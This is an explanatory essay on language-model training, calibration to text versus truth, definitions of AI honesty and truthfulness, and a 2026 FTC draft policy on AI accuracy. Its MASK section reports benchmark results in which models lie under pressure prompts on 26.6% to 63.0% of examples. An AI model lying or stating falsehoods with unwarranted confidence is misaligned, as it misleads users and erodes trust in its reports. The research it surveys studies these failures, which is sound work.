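# Truth about the World and Fidelity to Training Text in Language Models

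## How a language model learns from text, and the two things its probabilities can match

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening words of a sentence, it returns a probability for every word that might come next, and software can produce whole sentences and documents by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and other AI assistants are built on language models. The model learns its probabilities from a very large collection of writing, which is an imperfect record of the world because people sometimes write things that are false and never write down most of what is true. A model's probabilities can therefore be accurate in two senses, by matching how often people make a statement in writing or how often statements of that kind are true.

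### Training by prediction

Language models handle text in units called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In mathematical terms a language model is simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, as Kalai and Vempala (2024) put it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

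p̂(t₁ … tₘ) = p̂(t₁) × p̂(t₂ | t₁) × … × p̂(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Here p̂ is the model's distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". A model that predicts one token at a time therefore also assigns a probability to every possible document, and it can be used to predict text or to generate it.

Training starts from a model whose predictions are useless. At each position in each training document, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This penalty is close to zero when the probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss. Lowering this loss is equivalent to raising the probability that the model gives to the training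 text.

An artificial example makes the consequence visible. Suppose that 100 training documents answer the same yes-or-no question, in identical words up to the answer itself. The answer is yes in 70 of them and no in 30. The truth is no. If the model gives yes the probability q, its average penalty at the point where the answer appears is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This expression is smallest at q = 0.70, where it equals 0.61. The penalty is 0.69 at q = 0.50 and 0.76 at q = 0.90. A model that was almost certain of the true answer, no, and gave yes a probability of 0.01 would have a penalty of 3.23, more than five times the minimum. The formula includes the counts of the two answers but not which one is correct.

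In general, a model with no limit on what it can represent has the lowest loss when its probability for each next token equals the frequency with which that token follows the same context in the training data. Real models do have limits. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared these probabilities and frequencies for Pythia, a family of open models much smaller than today's leading ones. On a sample balanced between short and long, common and rare passages, the two matched almost perfectly for 20% of contexts. Agreement generally improved with model size and the amount of training, but a long tail of contexts showed large differences. In the example of the 100 documents, training therefore pushes a model towards 0.70, but an actual model may give a different value. Most passages longer than about 20 tokens occur only once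 in a training collection, so a newly worded question has no exact frequency for the model to reproduce, and the output depends on how the model generalises from similar text.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of models whose developers published the training data and code along with the models. They trained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. They also generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the family, so a current model's training text is no longer just a sample of what people have written. The text distribution, p, gives the probabilities with which documents or statements occur in the kind of text, human or synthetic, on which developers train a model. Training by prediction fits the model's probabilities, p̂, to a sample drawn from p, and the model's fidelity to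 the text is how close p̂ is to p.

### From base model to assistant

Developers call this first phase pre-training. A model that has been through only this phase is a base model, and it continues the documents it is given. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that companies building an assistant start with a base model because predicting text accurately requires many other abilities. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for instance, a model needs some equivalent of the procedure for long multiplication. Users can also get answers directly from a base model by giving it a transcript of a person talking with a helpful assistant, cut off where the assistant's reply should begin. The model is still only predicting text, but the most likely continuation of the transcript is a helpful answer.

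In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan considers the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", to which a model responds with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistical distribution of words in the vast public body of English text, even though the question seems to be about a historical event. The same operation completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". To a human reader, these completions relate to truth differently, since the first depends on an event on the Moon, the second only on the wording of a nursery rhyme, and the third on the plot of a novel. Shanahan finds no such distinction in what the bare model does, which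 is to generate likely sequences of words.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, accepts talk of the knowledge that a bare model encodes, and rejects reading this as the claim that a language model is "just" a predictor and contains no knowledge. The paper was about when people should use words such as "belief" to describe these systems. The observation also doesn't imply that the answer is wrong, because "Neil Armstrong" is the right reply to both the historical question and the question about words. But a good answer to the question about words is a good answer to the historical one only where the writing agrees with the facts.

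After pre-training, developers post-train the model by rewarding or demonstrating the answers they prefer. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, the developers had copies of the model attempt tasks in five areas, including scientific reasoning and following instructions, which covered when to decline to answer. A verifier scored each outcome, and training made the successful behaviour more probable. The developers then merged the copies and trained the merged model on demonstrations. According to Marks and colleagues, Anthropic's post-training reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and makes inaccurate or harmful ones less probable.

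According to Shanahan, post-training on human preferences changes the question a user in effect asks the model. The question becomes which words are likely to come next among those that users and raters would approve of. In Shanahan's example, a base model is equally likely to produce high praise or a crude insult about an invented politician. After training by raters told to favour neutrality, the model produces "a well-known politician". Such training can also favour accurate answers, but only as far as the raters or the scoring software can distinguish them from answers that merely look accurate.

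### Calibration

The usual standard for judging probabilities comes from weather forecasting. A single day, wet or dry, cannot refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, so forecasts have to be judged over many days. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. A graph of the observed proportion against the stated probability is then a straight diagonal line. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 30%, the forecaster is overestimating the chance of rain, and people who rely on the forecasts might do best to read "30%" as 20%.

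Calibration is a weak requirement. As Dawid notes, a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain satisfies it. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who separates the likely wet days from the likely dry ones can be equally well calibrated and far more informative.

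We judge rain forecasts by whether it rained, but we can compare a language model's probabilities with either what occurs in text or what is true in the world. Formal definitions of calibration differ in which of these comparisons they use.

### One question, four quantities

In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 documents contain the answer yes and 30 contain the answer no, and the truth is no. The *text share* of yes is 0.70. Anyone with access to the collection could calculate it by counting documents, without a language model.

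The *probability that a model gives* to yes is a property of the model and varies with its training and the prompt. For a base model completing the same sentence, it should be near 0.70. For an assistant it may be quite different, and Wagner and Abend (2025) illustrate why in *Express Your Doubts* with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone reporting a long series of tosses will write "heads" for 60% of them, but someone trying to predict as many tosses correctly as possible will write "heads" every time. For the same reason, post-training that rewards correct answers tends to concentrate a model's probability on a single best answer. An assistant might give yes a probability of 0.98 after learning from documents that were split 70 to 30, and that figure would measure neither the split in the documents nor the chance that yes is correct. To obtain that chance, Wagner and Abend recommend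 asking the model to state a probability as part of its answer, though they acknowledge that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too.

The *posterior given the text* is the probability that a rational reader would assign to yes after treating all 100 documents as evidence. It depends on how the documents were produced. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and assumes that each author independently had a 60% chance of being right. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. With 70 yes and 30 no, the final odds are 1.5⁴⁰, about 11 million to one in favour of yes. If the reader then learns that all 70 yes documents copied their answer from a single article, those documents count as one against 30, and the odds become about 128,000 to one in favour of no. The text share is 0.70 in both cases. If the true answer is no,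 a rational reader with no sign of the copying would be almost certain of the wrong answer, so the posterior can differ from the truth as well as from the text share.

The *truth* is that the answer is no. It does not depend on how many people have written otherwise.

### Two targets

Fidelity to the text and truth about the world are both reasonable things to want from a model. Kalai and Vempala make up a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" works well if its probabilities follow what people type. But if a program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences like Kalai and Vempala's, nearly all of them will be false, because the lunches they describe never happened. False sentences are acceptable to a novelist who wants a plausible continuation,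 or to a researcher who wants a realistic imitation of an internet forum, errors included.

Suppose instead that 100 people who want a factual answer ask a model the question from the example, and the model draws its answers in proportion to the text. About 70 of them receive a plain "yes", which is false, and the rest receive a plain "no". None of them sees that the documents disagreed. Displaying 0.70 beside the answer would not help much, since most people would read it as the probability that "yes" is correct. Wagner and Abend make a similar point about the shape of the Earth, with percentages based on a 2022 survey of American adults. A model that reproduced the spread of opinion would assert with full confidence in roughly one conversation in ten that the Earth is flat, although the scientific evidence does not support a probability anywhere near 10%.

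Even after extensive post-training, assistants still state falsehoods with confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than its predecessor but makes slightly more false claims. The company's testers also found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently despite being unsure.

The two targets often agree, however. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that language models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which recur throughout the training text. Nearly every document that names the capital of France names Paris, so a model that matches the text is also right. The targets can agree even where the documents conflict. Suppose the documents split 70 to 30 in favour of yes on each of 1,000 questions, and a model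 gives yes a probability of 0.70 on all of them. If yes is the true answer to 700 of the questions, the model's probabilities match both the text and the world. The question in the example is then one of the 300 on which most documents are wrong.

Something like this seems to occur in practice. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question from models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They treated the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and checked how often that group's answer was correct. For base models that answered in a word or a sentence, confidence and accuracy roughly matched across four sets of questions. The two no longer matched after post-training by reinforcement learning, or when models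 wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on the training loss. If a model were 70% confident on a group of questions where its favoured answer is the expected one only 60% of the time, slightly reducing its confidence would lower the loss, and training would probably make such an easy improvement. During pre-training, the expected answer is the one that appears in the text. For most questions in a standard test, that answer is also correct, so a base model's confidence can be a fair guide to its accuracy there. For a question like the one in the 100 documents, the same mechanism would push the model's confidence in the false answer towards 0.70.

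## What it means for a model to be truthful, honest or accurate

In the example of the 100 documents, a model that answers yes has given a false answer. It is harder to decide whether the model has also been dishonest, because it may have answered as its training text would lead anyone to expect, with no way to find out that most of the documents were wrong. Researchers' definitions of truthfulness and honesty differ in whether they compare a model's answer with the facts, the model's own beliefs, or the conclusion that the available evidence supports.

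### Statements, beliefs and facts

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system that makes statements:

- It is *truthful* if every statement it makes is true.
- It is *honest* if it believes every statement it makes.
- It is *undeluded* if everything it believes is true.

An honest system must also be truthful if it has no false beliefs. Otherwise, it will sincerely state falsehoods. Since no system that makes many statements is right every time, Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. They use the everyday notion of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, regardless of how often people write it.

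A system that had no beliefs and never stated anything would satisfy all three definitions. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to aim for both a high probability that whatever the system states is true and a high probability that it will state a given truth when asked.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the basis for rules that outsiders could enforce. Checking honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model has. A developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might deliberately make it hard to interpret. Honesty rules also leave a loophole, because a system rewarded in training for both honesty and a particular false statement can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. Large systems with many parts raise another problem, which Evans and colleagues illustrate with a company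 that misleads the public through a spokesperson who isn't lying, but sincerely repeats something other employees know to be false.

Checking truthfulness is difficult too, because nobody has a complete list of what is true. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. To judge what was feasible, an evaluator considers the information the system had, how well contemporary AI understands the topic, and the standards of evidence that apply to it. The system's reasons for making the statement don't matter. The acceptable risk of error varies with context, and a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if its wording is much more confident than that probability justifies.

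The posterior given the text is the quantity from the previous section that comes closest to this standard. Suppose again that 70 documents answer yes because all of them copied one article. If the system had no sign of the copying, a confident yes is false but not negligent, since a careful reader would have reached the same conclusion. The same answer is negligent if the documents share whole paragraphs and contemporary systems can recognise copied text.

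### Literal truth

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests truthfulness with questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. It counts a claim as true only if it describes "the literal truth about the real world", a standard the paper compares to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. Claims that hold only within a belief system or tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", count as false. Because answers can be vague or partly right, each one receives a score between 0 and 1, which can be interpreted as the probability that it is true.

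An answer is truthful on this test if it avoids asserting anything false. "No comment" and "I don't know" therefore count as truthful, even if the model in some sense knows the answer. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "No comment" to every question, so they also score whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised.

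### Honesty as agreement with belief

A model can do badly on a test of truthfulness just because it doesn't know the facts. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true, and accuracy as agreement between the model's beliefs and the facts. A model can therefore be honest while holding false beliefs, or lie often despite knowing the facts.

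Each of Ren and colleagues' 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each example, human contributors wrote a "pressure prompt" describing a situation in which the model has a reason to state something false. Some situations involve a direct lie to the user, and others involve producing text, such as a press statement, that could deceive somebody else. The researchers gave the model this prompt and then, separately, asked it about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. Another language model recorded the answer that each reply implied, and a program compared the answer under pressure with the neutral ones. When the neutral answers conflicted, the researchers classed the model as having no belief on the matter and did not count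 its answer under pressure as a lie. They did not count evasive replies as lies either.

They tested 30 models. Among the ten for which they list exact rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. No model they show was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate and, if anything, to lie more. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, on a scale from −1 to 1. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates describe models from early 2025.

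The measurements seem fairly sound. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also followed up GPT-4o's replies by removing the pressure and asking whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. However, the test treats a pattern of consistent answers to neutral questions as a belief, and nearly unanimous training text would produce that pattern whether or not the text is right. MASK can show that a model departs from its usual answer under pressure, but not whether that answer comes from weighing evidence or from repeating what most documents contain.

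### Honesty as a response to evidence

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use "honest" in another sense. They propose a system called the Scientist AI, which would assign probabilities to statements, and they call it honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". By non-strategic they mean that each probability depends only on the data, the prior assumptions and the type of model, and not on any preference about the effects of giving an answer.

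Bengio and colleagues take the posterior given the data as the target, which they distinguish from the true distribution of events. They accept that the posterior can be mistaken if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad, or the assumptions about how the data arose are wrong. Limited computing power can add further errors.

In the previous section, a reader who assumed that the 100 authors worked independently got odds of about 11 million to one in favour of yes. A system that reported those odds could be honest in this sense while being almost certain of a falsehood. If authors often copy from each other and the system ignores this, it will also be poorly calibrated, and claims to which it assigns a 99.99% probability will be false much more often than once in 10,000.

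Bengio and colleagues also separate *communication acts*, the recorded facts that somebody asserted something, from the claims themselves. If 70 authors wrote "yes", the system would treat the fact that they wrote it as an observation, and would have to estimate the probability of the hypothesis that the answer is yes. The number of people making a claim would serve only as evidence, and its weight would depend on who they were and how they knew.

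### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish their own honesty standards. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rules out white lies and false impressions created on purpose through selective framing or technically true statements. Claude should also be calibrated about its own confidence. These norms apply to sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay or playing a role a user has set up doesn't count as lying. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, say its models should not mislead users by intentionally telling untruths or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding.

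Both standards resemble what Evans and colleagues call *broad truthfulness*, which includes being clear, being open about the limits of one's knowledge, and not using true statements to mislead. Evans and colleagues preferred the narrower aim of avoiding falsehoods because outsiders can check it more easily. The companies' rules against deception concern intent, so a sincere mistake does not break them. Companies have not always distinguished honesty from accuracy when testing. Ren and colleagues object that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as checking whether models were "providing accurate and factual information", which is a test of accuracy.

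### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose a model has learned the claim that cracking your knuckles often can give you arthritis, and gives that answer however a user words the question. Lin and colleagues list this among the false answers to their questions. By the definitions of Evans and Ren, the model is honest because it states what it consistently affirms. The answer is probably also a negligent falsehood, since evidence against it is easy to find and current models can understand that evidence. Under the standard in Bengio's paper, the judgement depends on why the model gives the answer. It would be honest but mistaken if its evidence favoured the claim, whereas a model that repeats the claim because it is common has not weighed it against the medical evidence.

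A model trained only on books printed before 1900 might state that Jupiter has five moons. Jupiter has dozens, so the claim would fail a test of literal truth. The model could still be honest in MASK's sense. Evans and colleagues would not penalise it for a claim that all its information supported, but they would hold a developer responsible for giving a system misleading information. A company that sold this model as a guide to modern astronomy could therefore be at fault even though the model was not negligent.

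A careful reader of the same books might have avoided the error. Astronomers had found the fifth moon only in 1892, nearly three centuries after the first four, and another discovery was quite possible. The posterior probability that astronomers knew of five moons would be close to 1, while the probability that there were only five would be lower. The output of a model that learned to repeat the sentence "Jupiter has five moons" would not reflect that difference.

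Statements about astrology and fiction are hard to judge by a literal standard because people often speak from inside a tradition or a story. If someone asks what Libras are like, the answer "friendly" is false by TruthfulQA's standard, but "astrologers describe Libras as friendly" can be true. Anthropic's constitution is more permissive, and allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes the presumption clear, such as when explaining what a religious teaching means to believers. Fiction can still produce ordinary falsehoods when a model presents it as fact. When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, one of its answers was that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. Ren and colleagues exclude obviously fictional settings from their test because a model playing a part may not be trying to deceive anyone.

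Contested moral claims are even harder to evaluate, because on the everyday notion of truth, "eating meat is wrong" is true if and only if eating meat is wrong, which gives an evaluator nothing to check. MASK excludes subjective and widely debated questions. The system that Bengio and colleagues describe accepts only statements that are either true or false, so whether it could assign a probability to a moral claim depends on whether such claims are true or false at all, which philosophers dispute.

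When evaluators cannot settle a question, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would treat overconfident statements as negligent and allow suitably tentative ones. Even "It seems to me that the Earth is flat" would be acceptable if the system added that almost every scientist disagrees. They note that stating a probability does not necessarily make a claim tentative. A system that claimed to have considered all the evidence and found God "exactly 72% likely to exist" would be making a confident claim, because it would imply that further evidence would hardly change the figure. The same approach could extend to moral questions, though it would regulate how confidently the model makes a claim and leave open whether the claim is correct.

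A base model may have no beliefs. Taken literally, the definition in *Truthful AI* would then make every assertion by a base model dishonest, because the model wouldn't believe what it stated. MASK gives the opposite result. If a base model draws its answers in proportion to the 100 documents, yes with probability 0.70 and no with probability 0.30, the chance that three independent answers agree is 0.70³ + 0.30³, or 0.37. About 63% of the time, the researchers would record "no belief" from the three neutral questions alone, and would not count whatever the model stated under pressure as a lie. One could avoid the conflict by denying that a base model asserts anything, in line with Shanahan's description of it as a generator of likely sequences of words. But its sentences can still be true or false, and they can still mislead a user, which is a practical reason to check them against the facts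 first.

### Accuracy in US consumer law

The US government has recently had to choose its own measure. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces the law against deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement. The statement was to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models" (FTC, 2026). The phrase presupposes that the outputs were truthful before they were altered.

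The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 1 July 2026. They argue that because AI companies promote their systems as producing the best output that technology and resources allow, consumers reasonably expect systems whose objective is "to produce truthful and accurate outputs" (quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, 2026). As an example of such promotion, the draft cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). In the FTC's view, a company that secretly trains its system towards another objective misleads consumers and is likely to break section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. One of the FTC's examples is a developer who trains a model to distort answers to factual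 questions in order to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts.

The draft therefore judges a company's conduct by what users expect, and the facts matter because users expect accuracy. As the law firm Steptoe explains, inaccurate outputs and hallucinations do not violate section 5 by themselves. A system that often states falsehoods can therefore be lawful. A company may also prioritise another objective if it tells users so clearly and conspicuously, although a general disclaimer is unlikely to be enough. Concealing a change of objective can be unlawful whatever the motive. If a company's model answered yes in the example because most documents did, the company would not have deceived anyone under this theory. It probably would have if it knew that the answer was no and secretly trained the model to give the same answer for a sponsor.

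ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by another law firm, explains that the draft's test for deception depends on whether the company deliberately made the system's answers worse to serve some other goal. This test involves the unaltered model indirectly, because deciding what counts as worse requires some idea of the output the company would otherwise have produced.

The FTC fears that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, whose revised version takes effect on 1 January 2027, could push companies into distorting accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination. It argues that federal law overrides a state law that forces companies to deceive consumers. PPC Land notes that no court has tested this theory and that the draft does not define where routine safety training ends and prohibited steering begins.

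Commenters attacked both the legal reasoning and the idea of an official standard of accuracy. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the FTC assumes a promise of accuracy that its own rules require it to prove. Those rules call for outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand an implied claim when its meaning isn't evident from the claim itself. The ACLU (2026) points out that some uses of AI models are speech or editorial activity that the First Amendment protects. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. Evans and colleagues had similarly warned in 2021 that political interests could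 capture the bodies that judge AI truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda.

There is also a case for federal involvement. In its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer-protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. Comments on the proposed statement closed on 31 July 2026, and the Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August. Even a final version would have limited force, since a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency gives, as the law firm BCLP (2026) notes.

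### Whether altering an output makes it less true

ZwillGen's main objection is that models are not truthful by default. A model that has learned only to predict text reproduces the patterns in its training data, including conflicting views, and developers have to work to make it reliable. Early facial recognition systems, for example, learned mostly from the faces of white men and performed worse on everyone else. Developers improved them with broader training data and other deliberate changes, and the same changes that reduced bias also increased accuracy.

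A model already learns a good deal of information about the world in pre-training, and later training can damage it, as the calibration results of Nakkiran and colleagues suggest. ZwillGen's objection therefore goes too far in attributing every gain in factual reliability to engineering done after pre-training.

The best argument for the FTC's concern is that if a developer changes a model's answers for reasons unrelated to their truth, any that remain correct are correct only by luck, and users cannot tell which ones they are. Evans and colleagues would call the resulting falsehoods lies if the developer had strongly selected them for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth. Suppose a lender's records show that 90% of borrowers in one group repaid their loans and 95% in another. If a user asks what the records show, a model trained to say that the rates are equal gives a false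 answer, even if the developer's motive is good.

But a user may want to know how likely people in each group are to repay, and the records may be a poor guide to that. If the lender often failed to record payments from the first group, the 90% would match the records but underestimate repayment, and raising it could bring the model closer to the truth. Comparing the model before and after the change would not show which description is right. That would require evidence about repayment from outside those records, such as bank statements.

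Many outputs can't be checked against a fact. ZwillGen asked three leading assistants to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and received three different lists, none of them objectively the best. Whether to grant a loan is a similar question, because the answer depends on how much risk the lender should accept and what it owes applicants, as well as on the probability of repayment. A developer who changes the model's recommendation may make the decision more or less fair or profitable, but makes the model less truthful only if the model also misstates the probability of repayment or the reasons for its recommendation.

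## What calibration is measured against

An evaluator can check a model's probability for an answer against how often the answer appears in text or against whether it is true, and a model can pass either check and fail the other. Wagner and Abend list several published studies that conflate the two checks.

### Calibration to the text

Kalai and Vempala define calibration for a program that generates text. Their definition applies to pieces of information, such as the claim that a particular person ate a tuna sandwich on a particular day, whatever words express it. In their simplified setting, each document contains at most one such piece. Let p(y) be the probability that a natural document contains the piece of information y, and p̂(y) the probability that a document written by the model does. The model is text-calibrated if, for every probability z,

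average of p(y) over all y with p̂(y) = z is equal to z

Suppose only four statements ever occur in text, with frequencies 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that generates them with exactly those probabilities is text-calibrated. So is a model that uses 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, because the two statements at 0.4 have an average frequency of 0.4. A model that gives all four a probability of 0.25 is also text-calibrated, like a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. A model that uses 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 is not, because the statement at 0.7 has a frequency of only 0.5. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group the statements by the model's probability, find the gap between each group's total probability and total frequency, and halve the sum of the gaps. Here the gap is 0.2 for the statement at 0.7 and 0.2 for the three at 0.1, so the miscalibration is 0.2.

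None of these calculations would change if the most common statement were false.

Earlier work on language models mostly checked calibration token by token, testing, for example, whether about 30% of the tokens given a probability of 0.3 turn out to be the actual next token. Kalai and Vempala argue that this reveals little about facts. Their example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. It is naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produces gibberish. A fact can also be worded in many ways, so a model that almost always names Paris may still give a low probability to any one sentence that does so. Multiple-choice questions are an exception, because the whole answer is a single token, the letter of the chosen option.

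Counting facts instead of tokens requires an evaluator to recognise every wording of every fact, which may be impossible for a large model, though researchers can do it in small artificial settings. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports simulations in which giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, made the model markedly less text-calibrated and in some cases halved the rate at which it generated falsehoods. This fits Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which relies on their definition to set a lower bound on how often a text-calibrated model generates falsehoods.

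### Calibration to the world

A model is world-calibrated if, for every probability z,

Pr(a statement is true | the model gives it probability z) = z

Checking calibration requires a source of truth, usually an answer key. The standard measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the fraction correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the error is (0.2 + 0)/2, or 0.1.

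The two definitions use probability differently. In the version for text, p̂(y) is how often the model generates a statement unprompted, which is tiny even for "Paris is the capital of France" because most documents are about something else. Comparing the targets requires fixing a question and looking at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The frequency in text then becomes the text share.

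Some researchers use "calibration" to mean a model's ability to sample from a specified distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests whether a model asked for a random number from such a distribution produces numbers with the right frequencies. A model could do this perfectly and still be unreliable about both facts and training text.

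### Where the training loss is lowest

Pre-training lowers the expected value of −log p̂(x), where x is a document from the text distribution p. With natural logarithms, the difference between a model's loss and the loss of a model that matches the text exactly is

L(p̂) − L(p) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p̂(x)]

This difference is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = p̂(x)/p(x) gives

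Σ p(x) ln [p̂(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [p̂(x)/p(x) − 1] = Σ p̂(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the documents that can occur in the text. Reversing the sign gives L(p̂) ≥ L(p), and the two are equal only if p̂ = p.

The proof depends only on where the examples come from, so the same loss has a different minimum when the examples are statements labelled true or false. Take a group of statements that a model has no means of telling apart, of which a fraction r are true. If the model gives each of them a probability q of being true, its average loss is

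−r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = r. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability equals the probability of truth. If the model can tell the statements apart, r is either 0 or 1 for each one, and the loss is lowest when the model is certain and right.

In the running example, 70 of 100 documents answer yes, but the correct answer is no. The table shows the loss of two models against each target.

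| The model's probabilities | Loss against the text | Loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| yes 0.70, no 0.30 | 0.611 | 1.204 |
| yes 0.01, no 0.99 | 3.227 | 0.010 |

The figures in the right-hand column are −ln 0.30 and −ln 0.99. Training on the documents favours the model in the top row, and training on a correct label favours the one below it. Both kinds of training use the same loss formula.

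Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that real training does not reach p̂ = p, which would require prohibitively large amounts of data. But they give a simple reason to expect a model to be roughly text-calibrated anyway. Suppose the statements to which a model gives more than some threshold probability make up 60% of what it generates but only 50% of the text. If their probabilities are multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 at s = 1, so making s slightly smaller lowers the loss. The slope at s = 1 is zero only if the two percentages are equal. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish training with only a small gap between them.

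An outsider can estimate the gap by comparing a sample of training text with a sample of the model's output, without knowing whether the statements are true. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that agreement at one threshold is weaker than a low expected calibration error, which covers every level of confidence.

### When the two targets agree

A model that gives every answer a probability equal to its text share is also world-calibrated if, among answers with text share z, a fraction z are true. This is because the model gives probability z to exactly those answers. A model that is only text-calibrated may give the same probability to answers with different text shares. The same condition still makes it world-calibrated, as long as it does not tend to give different probabilities to true and false answers with the same text share.

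The targets agree when writers disagree with the majority about as often as the majority is wrong, even if the text is often inaccurate. They agreed in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where the documents split 70 to 30 and the majority was wrong on 300. Suppose instead that the documents are unanimous on each of 1,000 questions and wrong on 50. The text is 95% accurate, but a model that matches it is certain of every answer and wrong one time in 20.

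Ordinary exam and trivia questions probably come close to this. The answer key usually agrees with reference works, and so does most other text on the subject. People who don't know the answer to an obscure question rarely write about it, and those who make mistakes tend to make different ones, so any one false answer rarely makes up a large share of the answers in the text. When a model has little information about a question, it spreads its probability over many answers, and its confidence and accuracy are both low.

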